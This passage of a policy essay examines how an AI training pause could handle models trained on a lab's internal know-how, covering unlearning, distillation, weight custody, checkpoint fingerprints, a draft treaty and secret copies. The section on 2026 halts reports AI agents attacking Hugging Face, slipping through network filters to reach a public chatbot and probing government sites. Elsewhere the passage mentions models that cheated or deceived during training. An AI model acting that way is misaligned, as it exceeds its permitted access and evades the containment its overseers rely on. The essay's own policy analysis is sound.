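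A lab would find it easier to leave its own files out of training data than to leave out medical texts, because it knows where its files are stored. But it would also have to check for copies in less obvious places, such as agent transcripts and AI-generated training data. This approach helps only with future models, because removing the know-how from an existing model this way would require retraining it from scratch, which a pause would forbid.

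Distillation can remove knowledge with less computation than full retraining. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) applied unlearning to a model, then trained a new one from random weights to imitate its outputs. The new model copied the useful behaviour but not the knowledge that unlearning had hidden, and in some tests it relearned the removed subject almost as slowly as a model that had never trained on it. A variant that started from partly scrambled weights achieved similar protection with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation of full retraining. The main experiments used very small models, with about 100 million parameters, and removed whole subjects such as Korean or multiplication.

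In the same study, the researchers also trained a model that knew the unwanted subject to match the outputs of one that had never learned it. The two then gave nearly identical answers, but the first model relearned the subject much faster than the second learned it. An inspector therefore can't confirm that the know-how is gone just by questioning a model, and has to try retraining the model on the subject.

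Even at 60 per cent of the cost, distilling a frontier model would be a very large training run, so a pause agreement would need an exception for it. If the lab had added its internal material through continued pretraining and kept a copy from just before that stage, it could instead go back to that copy and delete the later version.

### Separating a lab's secrets from general skill

All these methods need a boundary between what to remove and what to keep. That boundary is clear for some training know-how, such as a lab's unreleased settings, its internal function names and the dates of its failed runs. The lab could list these, and an inspector could ask the model about each. The judgment to use them is harder to separate, because a model trained on thousands of bug fixes may be better at finding bugs in any code, and the lab will want to keep that skill for its ordinary products.

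Deeb and Roger say their test does not work for skills such as coding. It relies on facts that cannot be inferred from one another, whereas practice on one programming problem helps with the next. If a model showed a skill after retraining, there would be no simple way to tell whether the unlearning method had failed to remove it or the retraining had taught it again. O'Brien and colleagues likewise suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies that a model can pick up almost anywhere.

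Removing one subject also makes a model worse at neighbouring subjects. In *DETER*'s largest model, filtering out medicine raised the prediction error on correct answers by 1.27 for medical questions, 0.44 for biology and only 0.03 for general subjects. One lab's methods for training frontier models probably overlap with ordinary machine learning more than medicine does with biology, because most of them are variations on published techniques. If the K2 team had kept its learning-rate rule secret, unlearning might have removed the exact constants, but a model that can explain why larger models need lower rates could still help a new team find those constants again with a few small tests.

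A model stripped of the know-how could also use any internal files that somebody gave it. When given the relevant text in the prompt, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on questions about the biology left out of their training data. Unlearning would therefore do little good if a former employee had kept copies of the lab's incident reports.

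## Who would control these models during a pause

OpenAI halted some of its training twice in 2026, and Anthropic postponed a training run. Each company chose what to stop and when to resume, and each kept its existing models. A longer pause imposed from outside would raise questions that neither company had to answer, mainly who would hold the weights and what the holder could do with them.

### The halts of 2026

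OpenAI's first halt followed a cyberattack by its agents on Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It then kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs went ahead. OpenAI also stopped frontier models from running on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the blocked jobs one by one and prioritized moving safety and alignment research to the newly secured systems.

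On September 20, an agent in another training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later halted all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the company's response quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The halt did not affect ChatGPT or the service that other companies build on, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. OpenAI lifted the halt on October 1.

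Under that wording, an OpenAI engineer could still have asked a frontier model questions during the halt, as long as the model used no tools. If the model had been trained on the company's incident reports, the engineer could have asked it about old training failures. The halt was meant to contain misbehaving agents, and it did little to restrict access to training know-how.

OpenAI has also suspended its own staff's access to a model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes the internal model, which was trained for very long tasks and failed in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI wrote new tests and added monitoring, then let some staff use the model again without needing anyone outside the company to agree that it was ready. A lab can therefore limit its own use of a model while keeping the weights.

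Anthropic at first resisted a pause like OpenAI's, arguing in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). On November 30, however, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He added that no incident had prompted the delay.

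One reader of that post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would spend the weeks on later stages instead, which outsiders can't determine. Even if the delay is genuine, its effect is small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

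All these halts were short, and the companies kept their staff and files, so the halts are weak evidence about a pause that lasts for years.

### Six possible arrangements

In a long pause, an internally trained model could end up in any of the six situations below. The answers are judgments, since nobody has tried most of these arrangements with a frontier model.

| Arrangement | Who could restart training fastest | Who could abuse the position | What happens if the pause collapses |
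|---|---|---|---|
| The lab keeps full use | The lab | The lab, by preparing its next run | The lab restarts at once, with years of preparation |
| The lab keeps the model under use limits | The lab | The lab, by disguising training research as permitted work | The lab restarts almost at once, with less preparation |
| An auditor or other third party holds sealed weights | The lab, once it gets them back | The holder's staff, or whoever can order a release | Labs and governments fight over release |
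| A government takes custody | The government, or a company it favours | The government | The government picks the winner |
| Several states hold the weights jointly | The states acting together | Any state that can block a release | States that agree open the file, or nobody can |
| The lab deletes the model | Whoever has the best archive and staff | Anyone who kept a copy | Cheats start ahead |

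By default, a simple ban on training would leave a lab with full use of its model. Its researchers could keep asking the model for help with designs, code and training data for a run they weren't yet allowed to start. Limits on use would be meant to prevent this, but much of the prohibited work looks like permitted work. An engineer who asks why a program runs out of memory on eight GPUs could be fixing a product for customers or preparing the next frontier model. An inspector would need the conversation logs, and probably some knowledge of the project, to tell which.

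A lab could seal a model's weights with a third party, much as software companies sometimes deposit their source code with an escrow agent, who gives it to the customer if the company fails. The lab could encrypt the weights, deposit the file with one organisation and the key with another, and destroy its working copies. Neither organisation could then run the model alone. But a file that nobody opens for five years may be hard to use afterwards, because the lab's software and chips will have changed. Somebody would have to keep the old software too, and occasionally test that the model still runs.

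Government custody would prevent a lab from secretly using its own model, but it would create a larger problem, because a government that held several rival labs' models could combine know-how that the labs had kept from one another. The government might also not want the pause. Condon reported that in September President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A government with that view would be a questionable custodian, since it would hold the means of ending the pause.

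Joint custody can rely on mathematics as well as trust. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the secret key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one holder alone learns nothing about the key, but any two can draw the line and find the key. The United States, China and an international body could each hold a point.

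If any two of the three key holders can decrypt the weights, two of them can act against the third. Requiring all three gives each a permanent veto. Neither arrangement works if someone copied the weights before the lab encrypted them, and such a copy would also undermine deletion.

### Fingerprints of saved models

An inspector needs a list of a lab's models before sealing, limiting or deleting them. A lab saves many copies of a model, called checkpoints, during and after training. When the pause begins, the lab could file a fingerprint of each checkpoint with an auditor.

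The fingerprint would be a cryptographic hash. A standard method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight produces a completely different number, and there is no practical way to recover the weights from the number, so the auditor would learn nothing about the model. Two years later, an inspector could choose a server, calculate the fingerprint of the model on it and look for a match in the auditor's list. A match would show that the lab had not trained that copy since filing.

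Labs often convert weights to a less precise number format so that a model costs less to run, and this changes the fingerprint as completely as training does. The lab would have to file the converted versions as well, or repeat the conversion in front of the inspector. The inspector also can't use a fingerprint to find a checkpoint the lab left off the list, or a second copy of one it declared.

A fingerprint also doesn't show what went into the model. To record which training know-how a model might hold, the lab would need to file a second document with each fingerprint, listing the repositories, logs and chats it used in training. An inspector could check some of those entries with methods for detecting training data, which work best on material that was repeated in the data. Starting these filings before any pause would take little effort, because the people who assembled the data would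 still work at the lab and could say what was in it.

### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a proposal by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. Its 15 articles include detailed rules for chips, training runs and researchers, but they don't cover who would keep the weights of existing models or what would happen to labs' research records.

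The draft would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement would count as post-training, which would have a lower limit of 10²³ operations. Runs above 10²² operations would need advance approval, and smaller runs would need neither approval nor a report.

These thresholds would leave room to make an internally trained model during the pause. Training takes about six operations for each active weight and each token. For a model that uses all of its trillion weights, one pass through a billion-token codebase therefore costs

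6 × 10¹² × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²¹ operations.

One pass through the whole codebase is under the reporting threshold, and so are a hundred passes through five million tokens of incident reports, which would take 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A lab could therefore train a model on its rarest and most valuable records enough times for the model to retain many of them, without needing approval. With approval, it could make up to 16 passes through the whole codebase before reaching the ceiling.

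To get approval to train a model on its secrets, a lab would first have to show them to outsiders. It would have to give the treaty's technical body supervised access to all the training data and code, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to sign. The inspectors could not take files away, but they could remember what they read. The technical body could also demand the finished model, so it would gradually collect models trained during the pause, while older models stayed with their owners.

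The draft provides for much closer monitoring of people than of models. Governments would interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects, track where they were employed and place auditors in former AI labs. The draft cites the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 kept Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. It estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. An inspector could question an engineer who had tuned a lab's last training run, but would not be required to question the model trained on that engineer's notes.

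The ban on spreading prohibited research extends to teaching, so it might cover some of a model's answers. But the draft defines restricted research mainly as improvements to training methods and chips. An accurate account of how a lab trained last year's model would not improve either, so it would probably fall outside the ban unless the technical body widened the definition.

The November 2025 draft treaty concentrated on training because, according to its commentary, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much just by running. GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, so a treaty written now would also need rules for what existing models may do.

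A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice. It would first have to remove or disable, under supervision, its large chip clusters and other assets that could help it build superintelligence, such as equipment for making chips. Negotiators could read "assets" to include model weights, but a country that handed over a copy could easily keep another.

### Proposals for American companies

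*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown, suggests that the United States could start with domestic rules. After a short pause, companies might have to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power for outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. They would have to publish all the code and outputs from that research, with limited exceptions, to avoid disputes over whether it was really for safety.

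Under this rule, safety researchers who used an internally trained model would have to publish its answers, some of which could contain the lab's settings or code. The lab would then want to keep the model with the most know-how out of safety research, or ask for one of the exceptions.

Another option would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least a set time ago, perhaps nine months. This would normally exclude the newest models. During a pause, however, no new models would be trained, so after nine months every existing model would qualify, including any trained on internal material. The rule would stop restricting anything just as former staff began to forget what they knew. A regulator could prevent this by freezing the list of approved models on the day the pause begins.

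Amodei has proposed a similar waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, and Anthropic will experiment with 14 days. Lifland calculates that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, assuming the wait applies to every small improvement. If small improvements were exempt, a lab might fine-tune an approved model on last week's experiment logs and treat the result as already approved.

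Amodei also wants a law that would let the government block internal training and use as well as public releases, and put outside evaluators inside companies with roughly the same access as employees. No current rule requires labs to disclose which models were trained on internal records. The evaluators could find out by asking engineers, which would make them more useful for this than most of the technical tests.

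OpenAI has proposed a common limit on pretraining, based on log-perplexity and other measures, that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examine a simple version, under which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They support it but note that OpenAI has not named anyone to judge compliance. The limit would not apply to existing models.

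The limit's effect also depends on which text the judge uses to test models. OpenAI publishes its models' scores on its own code. If the judge used that code, a model trained on other parts of the codebase could break the limit without being much more capable, so labs would have a motive to leave internal code out of training. A shared test set would be fairer, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could make one fairly easily. But training on one lab's files would barely change a model's score on shared text, so the limit would no longer discourage labs from training on internal code.

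### Keeping the know-how or destroying it

In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. For someone with these views, a law that locked up American labs' know-how would be worse than one that only stopped their training, because it would also slow their recovery if a rival broke the agreement.

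Lifland disagrees about the pause. He would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to go ahead, he would resume, but as slowly as the race allowed. That fallback works only if American companies still know how to train a frontier model. It would also do little to persuade Chinese negotiators if they knew that the companies had destroyed their models and records. Both men therefore have reason to keep the know-how, at least until a deal is in place.

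Safety research is another reason. A pause is supposed to give researchers time to learn how to control advanced models, and they need such models to study. A model trained on its lab's internal code and records might be especially worth studying, since it may have learned how the lab monitors AI systems. Records of failed runs also include cases where a model began to cheat or deceive. Engineers who resumed training without those records could repeat the failures with more powerful hardware.

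The argument for destruction starts from breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to build a dangerous system after deciding to cheat. The treaty proposal acknowledges that if countries destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more. It lets countries keep both, under supervision, because people benefit from existing AI services. A violator with chips would still need to know how to use them, and anything that preserves this knowledge shortens the delay. Larsen and colleagues similarly argue that someone may leak or steal advances that labs discover but can't yet use, and that a company that breaks the rules can catch up very quickly.

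Theft also becomes more likely with time and with the number of copies. Suppose that each site holding a model has a 2 per cent chance of having it stolen in any year, and that the risks are independent. Over five years, the chance of at least one theft is about 10 per cent with one site and 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, with ten. The 2 per cent is invented, but the comparison shows why a pause that left every lab in charge of its own models would be riskier than one that gathered them in a few places.

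Health officials have argued about the same choice with smallpox for decades. After vaccination eradicated the disease, countries destroyed their samples of the virus or sent them to two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. The World Health Organization's members planned to destroy the remaining stocks by the end of 1993 but have postponed it ever since, largely to allow more research on vaccines and drugs. In 2014, a worker clearing out a storage room near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s. Scientists have also published the virus's genome, so a skilled laboratory might be able to rebuild it even if both official stocks were destroyed.

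The smallpox case suggests that custody in two places can last a long time and that "temporary" preservation tends to become permanent. It also shows why destroying the official copies may achieve less than expected. For internally trained models, the case for destruction is even weaker in the first years of a pause, when former staff and intact archives could replace most of the lost know-how. After 20 years, most of the staff would have retired, and the models and archives together might hold most of the remaining know-how. Destruction would have the greatest effect then, provided it covered both the models and the archives.

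A sensible pause would therefore start by moving the models and the archives into a few secure places, and leave the decision about destruction for later. Waiting would give thieves more time to steal them, but deletion is irreversible and governments could still choose it years later.

### A lab goes bankrupt

Bankruptcy is a good test of the fifth premise, that controlling the model means controlling the know-how. A lab could plausibly go bankrupt during a pause, because the pause would stop it from building the products its investors had paid for.

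If an American lab went bankrupt in the third year of a pause, its weights and trade secrets would become assets for paying its debts, and its managers or a court-appointed trustee would have to try to get a good price for them. The DNA-testing company 23andMe went through a similar process in 2025. Its customers' genetic data was among its most valuable assets, and several states objected to a sale without the customers' consent. A drug company won the first auction, but the data eventually went to a nonprofit controlled by 23andMe's co-founder.

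An auction could easily send the model to a company in a country outside the pause agreement. That company could start training immediately, so it would probably bid more than one that has to obey the pause and might not use the model for years. The US government can block sales to foreign buyers on security grounds, and it can usually enforce safety laws against a bankrupt company even while other claims are on hold. In 2013 it let a Chinese firm buy most of A123 Systems, a bankrupt American battery maker, after an American buyer had taken the military contracts. But officials reviewing an AI lab would need to know that one of its models contained training know-how, and the lab might list that model among its assets only as "model weights".

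Meanwhile, the rest of the know-how would scatter beyond the control of the model's buyer. Former engineers would take jobs elsewhere. A rival might buy the code repositories in a separate sale, and a cloud company might close the lab's account over unpaid bills and later delete the experiment logs. The model's buyer would own some of the secrets and could sue people who misused them, but the engineers would still remember what they knew, and the buyer might have no original code or logs to check the model's answers against.

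The model could still be the best written record left of the lab's know-how. A pause agreement could prevent most of these problems by requiring each lab to name a custodian for its model in advance and set aside money for storage, much as some mining companies must fund a mine's closure before opening it.

### A state keeps a secret copy

If several states agreed to seal their labs' models in joint custody, one of them could secretly keep a copy. The draft treaty gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspicious site, which is long enough to move a drive containing the weights to another location.

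The state could also run the model without breaking the draft's chip rules, which would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s (a type of Nvidia GPU), or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The draft put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025 and their combined memory at 1,280 gigabytes. The largest *K2-Horizon* model, at 758 gigabytes, would fit, with memory left for the calculations. A small team could question such a model throughout the pause, and chip inspectors would have no reason to visit. An insider is more likely than an inspector to expose the secret, and the draft offers whistleblowers protection and asylum.

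A copy kept in violation of the rules is worth more if other states have deleted their models. As an invented example, suppose restarting frontier training takes 12 months without an internally trained model and eight months with one. A state that cheated by keeping a copy would then have a four-month lead if the others had deleted theirs, and no lead if they had kept them. Intact archives would shrink that lead to almost nothing. So strict rules on both models and archives would make cheating more rewarding, unless they also made it easier to catch.

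Know-how alone would not be enough for a state to resume training in secret. In the early 1990s Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's programme to enrich uranium with centrifuges, buried its plans and some of the parts in his garden in Baghdad. United Nations inspectors never found them, and he gave them to American officials in 2003. Investigators found no sign that Iraq had restarted the programme in the meantime. A state with a hidden model would likewise need equipment, in this case thousands of chips to train the model's successor, and the draft treaty concentrates on those chips.

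In both cases, someone who holds the model and can run it can use whatever know-how it retained. This part of the fifth premise is true. But the premise also requires the holder to be able to keep that know-how from others, which is false as long as others can reach another copy, the archive or the former staff. It would become true only if a single holder had the last model after all of those were gone, and the other parties to a pause would have no reliable way to confirm this.
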